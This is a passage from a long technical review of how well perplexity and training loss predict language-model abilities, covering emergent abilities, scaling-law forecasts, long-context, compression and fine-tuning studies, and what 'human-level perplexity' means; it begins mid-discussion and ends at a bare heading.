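Barnett answered that researchers measure task performance as well as perplexity, and can study how the two are related. He pointed to the nearly straight line for Meena. He accepted that some abilities, perhaps arithmetic, might jump while perplexity changed smoothly, but he expected such cases to be much harder to find than smooth ones. He asked the other side to name a measurable ability that would jump. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said that people usually extrapolate the tasks they care about, not perplexity. He offered to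 forecast benchmark scores and revenue from their past trends, and doubted that his critics could forecast them better.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who sided with Branwen, objected that the important events are often milestones that are hard to define even afterwards, let alone bet on. Another participant compared perplexity with the density of transistors on a chip. Nobody could have predicted the smartphone from a graph of transistor density, but the graph gave good reason to expect large changes.

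Part of the disagreement was about what to predict. Branwen claimed that we can't predict from *loss* which abilities will come when, and Christiano largely conceded this by proposing to extrapolate performance on each task from its own history. That method works only for tasks that someone is already measuring and on which models have begun to improve. The results from Du and colleagues fit both accounts, since performance on eight of the 12 tasks followed the pattern Barnett expected, while improvement on the other four came without warning.

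### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models can't predict it. A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) argued that the sudden jumps in performance come from the researcher's choice of metric.

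Suppose that the answer to a problem is 20 tokens long and that a test gives credit only if all 20 are right. Five models of increasing size each have half the loss of the one before on the tokens of the answer. For simplicity, each model gives every correct token the same probability and samples its answer from its probabilities:

| Loss per answer token, in bits | Probability of each correct token | Average credit out of 20, scored token by token | Chance that the whole answer is right |
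|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 14.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 16.8 | 3% |
| 0.125 | 0.92 | 18.3 | 18% |
| 0.0625 | 0.96 | 19.2 | 42% |

On a test of a few hundred questions, the first two models would both score about zero, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly between the third and the fifth. Yet the loss halves at every step, and a score that gives credit for each correct token rises without a jump. Quanta Magazine (2024) reports that when Schaeffer and his colleagues tested addition with metrics that reflect how much of the digit sequence is right, the models' improvement looked gradual and predictable.

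The all-or-nothing score is still valid, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Someone who needs correct sums gets little from the first three models and a lot from the fifth. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out, choosing a metric also means deciding what counts as mastering the task. The gradual score is mainly useful for forecasting. In this example, anyone who knows the trend in the loss on the answers can calculate when the jump will come. A model's overall perplexity isn't enough for that, because these 20 tokens have almost no effect on it.

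Some jumps remain when the scoring rule changes. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability that the models gave to the correct option, which can change by any amount. This score stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, so lower is better. But a model can lower its Brier score without learning any answers. On a question with four options, its expected score is 1.5 if it puts all its probability on one option at random, and 0.75 if it gives each option 25%.

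*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks, such as modular arithmetic and writing words in the phonetic alphabet, where the choice of metric doesn't seem to explain the jumps in performance. It also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps across many tasks. Four models with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get a value of 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence even though the last step is plainly a jump.

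Chance in training is another possible source of jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares networks that learned addition from different random starting points. To avoid an all-or-nothing score, it uses the highest loss on any token of the answer. The networks still fell into separate groups. With networks like these, the average over many training runs could rise smoothly even though each run either produces the ability or doesn't. A developer who can afford only one large run would then see a jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps.

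### Forecasting in two steps

To forecast the score of a model that nobody has trained yet, researchers often go through loss. First they fit a scaling law to small models and extend it to the planned amount of computing power, or compute (C). Then they fit a curve that turns loss into a score, usually an S-curve between the level of guessing and a maximum:

loss = E + a/C^b

score = guessing level + (maximum − guessing level) / (1 + e^(k(loss − midpoint)))

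The constants a, b and k, the midpoint and sometimes the maximum come from the data, along with the irreducible loss E.

In 2020, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* applied this method to the eight sizes of GPT-3. Scores in most task categories rose roughly in a straight line as loss fell on a logarithmic scale. The main exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling letters and a set of questions written to fool language models. On the first two, scores didn't improve at all among the smaller models and then rose fast.

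Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested how well such forecasts would have worked. It covers 36 model sizes from 11 families and estimates each model's loss from its size and amount of training data. The researchers hid the scores of the models with the lowest losses, fitted S-curves to the rest and checked the predictions. For models with up to ten times as much compute as those in the fit, the average error was 6 percentage points on two large collections of tasks, MMLU and BIG-Bench. Single tasks were less predictable, with errors under 10% for more than half of them but much larger for some. The forecasts also needed models that had already made some progress, since scores close to guessing give little indication of when a steep rise will begin. An average over many tasks may be easier to predict because jumps at different points cancel out,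 which is the reason Branwen gave for the smoothness of loss.

Both steps introduce errors, and the second can magnify those from the first. On an S-curve from 0% to 100% with its midpoint at a loss of 2.0 and k = 10, a forecast loss of 2.00 gives a forecast score of 50%. If the loss turns out to be 2.05, the score is only 38%, so a 2.5% error in the loss becomes a 12-point error in the score. Near the top or bottom of the curve, the same error in the loss would barely change the score.

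The curve itself may also be wrong. Suppose the true curve levels off at 50% and has its midpoint at a loss of 2.07. At a loss of 2.3, it predicts a score of 4.6%, and the curve above predicts 4.7%, which is too small a difference to measure with an ordinary benchmark. At a loss of 1.8, it predicts 47%, and the curve above predicts 88%. Scores from weak models therefore can't show how high scores will go, even if the models' losses are known exactly. Finally, the method assumes that the larger model's scores will have the same relation to loss as the small models' scores, which may fail if the developer changes the training data before training the larger model.

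### Unreliable and reliable scaling

Two studies from 2025 seem to reach opposite conclusions about such forecasts. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho used results for 46 tasks, published by Samir Gadre and colleagues in 2024, to check how often the score follows a simple curve as loss falls. They counted a task as predictable if the points lay close to a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met this criterion. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden rise.

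Lourie and colleagues also found that the text used to measure loss can change which training data look better. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, they compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, another text collection. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models did better than C4 models with the same loss. The order reversed when they measured loss on program code. A likely reason is that a model's loss on C4 partly reflects how similar its training data are to C4.

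The pattern on a task also depended on details of the set-up. Ten of the tasks appear in a second project, DataDecide, and three of them showed a different pattern there. For example, Commonsense QA scores rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean trend in DataDecide, which used a different number of answer options. DataDecide's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal the trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

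Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, worked at Apple and trained their own models, in 130 runs with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. They dropped the intermediate step and predicted accuracy directly from compute. For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, they fitted the formula

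−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1, C is the compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For the five models in the example with 20-token answers, −log₂ of the chance of a fully correct answer is 20, 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25. This value halves whenever the loss halves, so the models follow the formula exactly if each halving of the loss takes the same multiple of compute. The formula can therefore produce what looks like a sudden jump in accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues don't claim to know why it fits, and a mechanism as simple as the one in the example wouldn't cover multiple-choice questions.

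They fitted the formula to smaller runs and predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a comparison of methods, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. The six multiple-choice benchmarks alone also give an average of 1.5, so the comparison may not have covered all 12.

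Krajewski and colleagues attribute the weaker two-step results to errors that build up from one step to the next. That is plausible, but in their averages the direct formulas also fit the smaller runs better, so the choice of curve for the second step may be partly responsible. Within their own runs, measures of loss still accounted for more than 95% of the variance in accuracy. But for models trained in the same way, compute alone was enough to forecast accuracy, and predicting loss first made the forecast worse.

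The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The 39% figure is the share of tasks that follow one family of curves, not the share on which better predictors score higher. Lourie and colleagues count a task as irregular if its scores stay flat and then rise, but Apple's formula might fit such a task. The formula cannot fit a task on which scores fall with scale, because the scores it predicts always rise with compute.

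The two groups also selected their evidence differently. Krajewski and colleagues chose 12 popular benchmarks, used one model design and one data mixture for their main results, and fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing. These choices are sensible for showing that a forecast can work, but they leave out many cases where it would fail. Lourie and colleagues took a broader set of tasks from other people's experiments, and they accept that better methods might make some of the irregular tasks predictable.

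The two papers agree on the role of training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, the formula still worked for general questions, but scores on code and mathematics were no better than chance. It is still unclear how common the irregular tasks are among the tasks people care about, and a set of 12 popular benchmarks can't settle that.

### How developers use loss

Krajewski and colleagues describe two such forecasts that large developers made for their own models. For GPT-4, released in 2023, OpenAI predicted performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is closer to Apple's direct method than to a forecast from perplexity. For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta first predicted the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark questions,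 then predicted the score from that loss. Both companies used quantities closer to the task than the average loss over ordinary text.

Recent work also uses loss on ordinary text to choose between designs before an expensive training run. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a study from New York University and Meta's research group FAIR, sets out a method for this. It was led by Nicholas Lourie, who also led the study in which task forecasts were called unreliable, but the new method still depends on a link between loss and ability. It assumes that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even if their designs or tokenizers differ. Lourie and colleagues take this assumption from other researchers' earlier experiments and don't test it again. If it holds, a developer can pick the design with the lower loss and expect better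 task performance, without knowing which tasks will improve or by how much.

This requires much less than forecasting a score, but even the trend in loss is easy to get wrong. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models with up to 268 million. The results depended mostly on how thoroughly they had tuned the training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings for each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings, and the share of combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss rose from 8% at 4 million parameters to 28% at 134 million. A good design can therefore look bad if the small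 model used to test it is poorly tuned.

Lourie and colleagues used the method to test where to put a Transformer's normalization layers, which keep the network's internal values in a stable range. The field had once taken years to settle this question. From small models, they correctly predicted that larger models work better with these layers before the main operations of each block instead of after them. They still advise against treating an extrapolated loss as precise, because small errors in the fit grow the further it is extrapolated.

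The method covers changes to the model, not to its training data. Adding more code or mathematics to the data may change what the model can do at a given loss, as Apple's C4 runs suggest, so anyone comparing data sets also has to test models on the tasks themselves. In DataDecide, Ian Magnusson and colleagues trained small models on different data sets and used the results to predict which data would be best for a larger model.

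## Models whose perplexity and task performance disagree

Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss get equal scores when they answer test questions straight after pretraining. Equal loss is a less reliable sign of equal scores after further training or compression, or when the inputs are very long.

### Equal loss, unequal transfer

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, compared models with almost no excess loss. Measuring excess loss requires knowing the entropy of the text, so the researchers generated artificial text from sources with known probabilities, including a random grammar. They trained masked language models, which predict a hidden token from the text on both sides, so the models' loss isn't a next-token loss.

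After pretraining, they trained a simple linear classifier on each network's internal features, leaving the network itself unchanged. The classifier had to identify part of the grammatical structure behind a sentence, at a different position in each task. The results on the grammar's text, which had an entropy of 3.196, were as follows:

| Source of the features | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
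|---|---|---|---|
| Network with normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Network trained to transfer badly | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| The true probabilities themselves | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The true probabilities have the lowest possible loss but gave the worst results, probably because a network has to compute something about the structure of a sentence before it can predict the hidden token. The classifier can use that intermediate information, but it may not be able to recover it from the final probabilities.

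Scaling up the models also improved accuracy at nearly the same loss, by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three kinds of artificial text. Accuracy kept rising even after the loss had stopped falling. Liu and colleagues explain this by the flatness of the solution, meaning how little the loss changes when the parameters change slightly. Many parameter settings give the same minimal loss, and training on small random batches of text keeps moving the parameters even after they reach the minimum. Liu and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that this movement drifts towards flatter solutions. On a further task, the normally trained network had a flatter solution than the one trained to transfer badly (a curvature of 8.0 compared with 19.3) and was 5.5 points more accurate. Their proof that the flattest solution transfers best covers only an artificial language of matching brackets.

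These results are consistent with those of Du and colleagues. Two models with no excess loss on a source of text give the same probabilities on text from that source, so using only their predictions gives the same results. The difference appears when someone trains a new classifier on the models' features or trains the networks further. Models of natural text may also be too far from the entropy of the text for this effect to matter much, and Liu and colleagues say that reaching it on real, large-scale data is currently too expensive.

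### Long inputs

A model can predict most of a long document well using only the few pages before each word. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* makes this point about models that kept a low perplexity on very long inputs. Developers had taken the low perplexity as proof that their models could handle such inputs, but it may have shown only that the models could use nearby text.

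*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares nine models' perplexity on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens with their scores on three benchmarks for long inputs. The correlations were −0.11, 0.31 and 0.33. They would have been strongly negative if lower perplexity went with better scores.

One of the benchmarks, LongEval, shows why. The prompt contains hundreds of lines, each with a name and a number, and the model must give the number on one named line. Most of the correct reply repeats the wording of the question, which even a model with a short context can predict, and only the digits depend on the distant line. Fang and colleagues tested two models on prompts of 2,000 to 28,000 tokens and found that perplexity on the digits closely tracked accuracy, whereas perplexity on the rest of the reply was almost unrelated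 to it.

Ordinary documents don't come with the important tokens marked, so Fang and colleagues use a strong model to find them. For each token, that model calculates how much the distant text helps:

gain = log p(token | all preceding text) − log p(token | the last 4,096 tokens)

A token counts as a key token if its gain is above 2 and its log probability given all the preceding text is above −2. With natural logarithms, this means the distant text raises the token's probability more than 7.4-fold, to above 0.135. Suppose a report defines an abbreviation near the beginning and uses it again 20,000 tokens later. If the distant text raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.6, the gain is 3.4 and the token counts. A token that rises from 0.001 to 0.01 has a gain of 2.3 but doesn't count, because it is still hard to predict. The new measure, LongPPL, is the tested model's perplexity on the key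 tokens alone.

LongPPL had correlations of −0.96, −0.86 and −0.84 with the three benchmarks. The results were about as good when a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, chose the tokens. Choosing them with the tested model didn't work, perhaps because a weak model leaves out the tokens it fails to predict.

The comparison covers only nine models, and they use several tokenizers, so comparing scores per token may account for some of the missing correlation for ordinary perplexity. The remedy also works less well when it separates the tokens less sharply. When Fang and colleagues gave every token a weight that rose with its gain, instead of leaving most tokens out, the correlations weakened to −0.43, −0.21 and −0.17. Their training experiments are stronger evidence that the key tokens matter. The team trained Llama-2-7B on long books, giving up to five times the normal weight to tokens that gained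 from distant text. After 200 steps the model scored 46% on LongEval, compared with 24% for a model trained with equal weights. The improvement on LongBench, a broader benchmark, was only 1.3 points.

Distant text helps with many other tokens, but usually only a little. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context improved the prediction of more than 40% of tokens in almost all settings. In the government reports, however, fewer than 10% of tokens had a gain above 2. Distant text may give a slight hint about the topic for many tokens and supply a specific fact for a few, which would explain both findings.

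LongPPL is useful only for text with enough key tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) leaves out documents with fewer than ten key tokens because their scores are occasionally extreme. For short reasoning texts, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found that two versions of LongPPL had correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

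### Compressed models

Developers often compress a finished model to make it cheaper to run. Quantization stores the numbers in the network with fewer bits, and pruning sets some of the parameters to zero. Developers commonly check whether the compressed model's perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, has stayed about the same.

Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, tested this check on financial tasks. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways and compared each version with the original. The classification tasks included judging the sentiment of financial news. The numerical questions mostly required calculations from company reports and tables, though one of the four sets was a multiple-choice finance exam. The original had average scores of 65.4 and 62.7 on the two groups:

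| Version | Type | WikiText perplexity | Points lost, classification | Points lost, numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 7.22 | | |
| SmoothQuant | quantization | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ | quantization | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ | quantization | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| RTN | quantization | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT | pruning | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda | pruning | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

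Perplexity ranks the six versions correctly for classification. For numerical questions, it ranks GPTQ second, although GPTQ lost more points than AWQ and RTN. On FinQA, a set of multi-step calculation questions, GPTQ scored 36.9% and AWQ scored 45.8%.

In classification, the model only has to give the right label a higher probability than the others, so its probabilities can shift a good deal without changing the answer, while a numerical answer requires a chain of correct steps. Pruning also sometimes stopped the model from finishing its answer. The worst affected version reached the limit of 2,048 tokens on about 45% of questions, usually while repeating itself or reasoning off track, whereas uncompressed models typically reached it on fewer than 4%.

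GPTQ's good perplexity may also be partly due to its sample text, which came from WikiText, as the test text did. GPTQ uses the sample to decide how to round the parameters, while RTN uses no sample and AWQ uses one only to set scaling factors. When Ye and colleagues gave GPTQ examples of financial tasks instead, it recovered 3.0 of the 5.5 points it had lost on numerical questions. They suggest that rounding based on general text preserves the understanding needed for classification better than the processing needed for calculation, but say their comparison can't establish this.

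Perplexity misranked only the three quantized versions, whose perplexities differ by less than 7%. The two pruned versions had the highest perplexity and did perform worst. GPTQ also lost more than AWQ on numerical questions in two other models, but only by about one point or less. A large rise in perplexity after compression is therefore a useful warning, but a model may lose its ability to calculate even when its perplexity rises only slightly.

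### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually for a particular kind of task. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested whether perplexity can identify which base model will do better after fine-tuning. They made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model by training it on another 100 billion tokens, changing the training objective, data mixture or filtering. They fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task and checked whether perplexity identified the better model in each of the 1,225 pairs.

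The variant with the lower perplexity performed better in only 33% of pairs on commonsense reasoning, 38% on questions answered using retrieved documents and 35% on questions answered from memory. Random guessing would have picked the better variant half the time. Perplexity was least accurate on the pairs with the largest differences in performance, which is hard to explain by chance.

A likely explanation is that the variants had different training objectives. Some were trained to predict the next token, others to fill in missing stretches of text, and others on a mixture of the two. A variant trained to fill in gaps would tend to do badly on next-token perplexity even if it had learned features useful for the tasks. When Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on missing stretches instead, the better score identified the better model in 61% to 70% of pairs. The score on retrieval questions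 after five worked examples did so in 70% to 77%. The result is therefore a strong reason not to use perplexity to compare models with different training objectives, but it is weaker evidence about models that were all trained to predict the next token.

Longer pretraining can mislead in the same way even when the objective and data stay the same. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was about 2% worse on standard benchmarks and up to 3% worse at following instructions, and it did no better than a copy trained on 1.5 trillion.

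To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had been pretrained longer. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than its sensitivity to noise grows, so perplexity after adding noise still falls with more pretraining. Later, the sensitivity grows faster than the model improves, and perplexity after adding noise begins to rise. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

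The small models also avoided a problem with the OLMo comparison, where the copies differed in learning rate as well as number of tokens because OLMo's developers had lowered the rate during the run. The effect may depend on model size, because it didn't appear in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues leave open whether longer pretraining would produce it in them.

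Pretraining settings can have a similar effect. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training. Stronger weight decay in pretraining led to better results after fine-tuning, and the model with the lowest pretraining loss didn't have the lowest loss afterwards.

### Instruction and reward training

Post-training favours good answers over typical continuations, so it can raise perplexity on web text considerably. Suppose the question "What is the capital of Australia?" is followed by the answer on 40% of the web pages where it appears, and by something else, such as another quiz question, on the other 60%. A base model that has learned these frequencies has a loss of 0.97 bits on the choice between answering and not answering. After instruction training, the model might answer 98% of the time. Its loss on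 the same pages is then 0.4 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 5.64, or about 3.4 bits.

Reward training also moves a model's probabilities away from those of web text. The model writes answers, a program or person scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. The score doesn't depend on how often people write such answers. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits the shift but doesn't reverse it.

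A rise in perplexity can also mean that the model has forgotten something. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on mathematics, code or question answering, perplexity on web pages rose, which they treated as a sign of lost knowledge. Perplexity alone doesn't show how much of a rise comes from forgetting and how much from a deliberate change in behaviour, so developers need tests on other tasks. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) ran such tests on models trained further in mathematics. Training on example solutions lowered the average score on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, left it essentially unchanged.

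The loss of the base model still helps to predict how well reinforcement learning will work. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a two-part formula to 36 reinforcement learning runs. One part uses pretraining loss to predict a reference level of reward, and the other uses model size and the number of training tokens to predict how fast the reward rises. The first part fitted better, so loss seems to predict the level of reward better than model size and token count predict how fast it rises.

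Measures closer to the task have had mixed results. In *RL Excursions*, models that solved more of the test problems within a given number of attempts generally also solved more after reinforcement learning. For individual problems, *What Will Post-Training Fix?* tested the probability that a base model gives to correct solutions written by a larger model. This probability is close to a perplexity on the right answers, but it was one of the signals that did worse than an existing post-trained model.

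In one case, loss predicted how much models would improve with further training better than a task score did. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) studied models that learn from example solutions before reinforcement learning. Repeating the examples more times kept raising the models' scores, but models trained on too many repetitions improved less during reinforcement learning. The problem was detectable before reinforcement learning began, because these models' loss on held-out examples had risen.

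### Reasoning before answering

A model can also get better at a task, without any change to its parameters, by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Suppose a web page contains "47 × 86 = 4042" with no working. A perplexity test gives the model the text up to the equals sign and records the probability it assigns to the correct answer, say 5%. The model can't write out its reasoning first, because the test supplies the page's own tokens.

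Someone who asks the model the same question can let it work in steps: 47 × 80 = 3760, 47 × 6 = 282, 3760 + 282 = 4042. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one. If the calculation takes eight small steps and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, it reaches the correct answer about 78% of the time. It still gives "4042" a 5% probability directly after the equals sign, so its perplexity on the web page is unchanged.

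In terms of probabilities, the chance of the correct answer is now an average over the reasoning that the model might write:

P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

The perplexity test measures P(answer | question) with no reasoning in between. When the model reasons first, its probability of giving the answer is a sum over all the reasoning it might write. This sum can be much larger than P(answer | question) if the model tends to write useful steps, or smaller if it tends to write misleading ones. Reward training can make useful steps more likely. It also changes the parameters, and therefore the perplexity, but the better answers come largely from reasoning that the model doesn't write during the perplexity test.

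OpenAI's models offer indirect evidence that ability can improve without a corresponding increase in pretraining. In September 2025, Epoch AI published *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. GPT-5 is newer and generally better at reasoning tasks, which fits the idea that post-training and reasoning at answer time can make up for less pretraining. This doesn't show that GPT-5 has higher perplexity, because OpenAI hasn't published comparable perplexities for the two models, and better data or a better design could have lowered GPT-5's loss with less compute.

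### When perplexities are comparable

Lower perplexity is good evidence of greater ability when two models learned from the same data with the same objective, are at the same stage of training, and are scored on the same tokens. If their training data differ, which model has the lower perplexity can depend on the test text, as it did for Lourie and colleagues' models trained on C4 and RedPajama.

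The test text should also contain enough of the tokens the task depends on, such as distant references for long inputs or worked calculations for numerical questions. It must be text that neither model wrote. Researchers sometimes use an outside model's perplexity to judge how fluent generated text is, but Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* that repetition and sentence length distort this measure.

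Comparing models at the same stage means comparing base models with base models and counting compression as a further stage. Even then, the comparison applies only to the models as measured. The two copies of OLMo-1B had the same training data, tokenizer and objective, and the one with more pretraining was better until both were fine-tuned.

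## Three meanings of human-level perplexity

Two models' perplexities can at least share a definition. When people come into the comparison, "human-level perplexity" can refer to any of three levels:

- The human predictor level is the perplexity that people reach when they predict other people's text.
- The entropy level is the perplexity of a perfect predictor of human text.
- The indistinguishability level is the perplexity at which a judge can no longer tell a model's text from human text over a stated length.

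Only the human predictor level depends on how well people predict. The other two depend on what people write.

### One phrase, two forms

Suppose half of all writers always write "that's", the other half always write "that is", and it's impossible to tell from the text so far which kind wrote it. A perfect predictor gives each form a probability of 0.5. Its loss at this point is 1 bit, so the entropy level is a perplexity of 2.

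Suppose also that people expect others to write as they do, and give their own form a probability of 0.9. Half the time they are right and lose only 0.15 bits, but the other half of the time they lose 3.32 bits. A model, meanwhile, has picked up a bias from its training data and gives "that's" a probability of 0.76:

| Predictor | Probabilities of the two forms | Loss in bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
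| Perfect predictor | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Model | 0.76 and 0.24 | 1.23 | 2.34 |
| Any one person | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.74 | 3.33 |

The model predicts better than every person, but its output still differs from human text. It writes "that's" 76% of the time, while human writers as a whole do so 50% of the time. A judge who knows both rates and sees one passage, equally likely to come from either source, can identify the source 63% of the time. If the judge instead sees 100 passages, either all by the model or all by different people, mistakes would be rare, because "that's" would appear about 76 times in the model's passages and about 50 times in the people's. So the model has passed the human predictor level but not reached the entropy level, and whether it has reached the indistinguishability level depends on how much the judge reads.

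The people in the example write human text but predict it worse than the model does. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found that, in practice, even small models that write less coherently than people predict web text better. They explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a language model has to learn how likely all the plausible ones are, including details that don't affect whether a text seems coherent. Predicting web text can also take more factual knowledge than one person can remember.

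Confusing the levels can reverse a conclusion. A 2020 presentation by Steve Omohundro listed a perplexity of about 12 for people and 20.5 for GPT-3, which would make people the better predictors. But as Shlegeris and colleagues explain, the figure of 12 comes from a 2017 study by Xiaoyu Shen and others, in which people made no predictions and instead rated sentences from "clearly inhuman" to "clearly human". Shen's group fitted a curve to the ratings and perplexities of several models, then extended it to find a perplexity for humans. The result is closer to an indistinguishability level for single sentences than to a human predictor level. It is a poor estimate of either, because the best model in the fit was a small network and the curve extends far beyond the data.

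### Writing text and predicting it

Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind the 2022 study, first published its results as an online post. Matthew Barnett, who had taken part in the 2021 dispute about GPT-3, objected there to the claim that language models are superhuman at language modelling. He thought most readers would take this to mean that they write better than people. He preferred to test whether a judge could reliably tell a long generated text from a real one, because a model whose texts passed as real could replace human writers. He compared next-token prediction to training a robot to play tennis by imitating professionals. The robot might learn to guess an expert's next muscle movement better than any person could, but he thought most people would call it human-level only when it played as well as a person.

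The researchers replied that they wanted to compare people and models on the task models are trained on. Barnett answered that a language model is formally a probability distribution over whole texts, and that splitting a text into next-token predictions is only a convenience. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that scoring whole texts doesn't improve how people compare with models. The log probability of a long text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so a model that does better than people token by token also does better on whole texts. Shah agreed that writing a novel is a different matter, but he thought it was as different from language modelling as composing music is from playing it.

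Barnett then asked how probable a model's article would be under the true distribution of human articles, rather than how much probability the model gives to human articles. A person's article should do well, since the distribution is made up of people's articles. A model's article would do very badly if it became incoherent in a way that no human article does. Shah replied that this measures how well someone produces samples, not how well they model the whole distribution. Even if he were better than a model at producing articles by Rohin Shah, he would not be better at modelling everything on the internet.

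The usual loss is −Σ p log q, where p is now the distribution of human texts and q is the distribution of texts that a person or model would write. Barnett's measure exchanges their roles:

Barnett's measure = −Σ q log p

The two measures can rank a person and a model in opposite orders. Suppose that the choice between "that's" and "that is" comes up ten times in an article. Every human writer uses one form throughout, so half of human articles have ten of one and half have ten of the other. A model with no memory of its earlier choices picks a form at random each time:

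| Source of the article | Loss on human articles | Barnett's measure |
|---|---|---|
| A person who always writes "that's" | infinite | 1 bit |
| The model with no memory | 10 bits | infinite |

As a writer, the person gives zero probability to the articles that use "that is", so her loss on them is infinite. She would do far better as a reader, because she would expect both forms and learn from the first one she saw. The model gives every human article some probability, but nearly all the articles it writes mix the two forms, which no person does. Barnett accepted part of this point, writing that a person's cross-entropy would probably be very high because people wouldn't think of some kinds of text that occur.

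Barnett's concern about next-token scores is reasonable, because incoherence can raise a model's ordinary loss only slightly. A perfect predictor's loss on the ten choices would total 1 bit, while this model's totals 10, but in an article of 1,000 tokens the extra 9 bits raise perplexity by only 0.6%.

Shah mainly objected to the target. If the task is to produce whatever people produce, people are optimal by definition and no model can exceed them. A model could fool every human judge and still have an inhuman trait they miss, which would make its texts nearly impossible under the true distribution. He acknowledged that the definition is slightly less one-sided when it compares a model with one person and takes everyone's text as the target, because the person can then fail too. Shah expected that a judge who learned over time would recognize him by his style. In the example, ten articles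 by one person all use the same form, whereas ten randomly chosen writers would all do so only once in 512 times.

Barnett's test is useful for finding out whether a model can stand in for a human writer, but no result on it would count as superhuman. A model can be superhuman on a prediction test, though that is little evidence that it writes well. Another comment in the discussion suggested that "human-level performance" should mean a perplexity between the entropy level and the human predictor level. The gap between these two levels depends on which people do the predicting.

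### Which people

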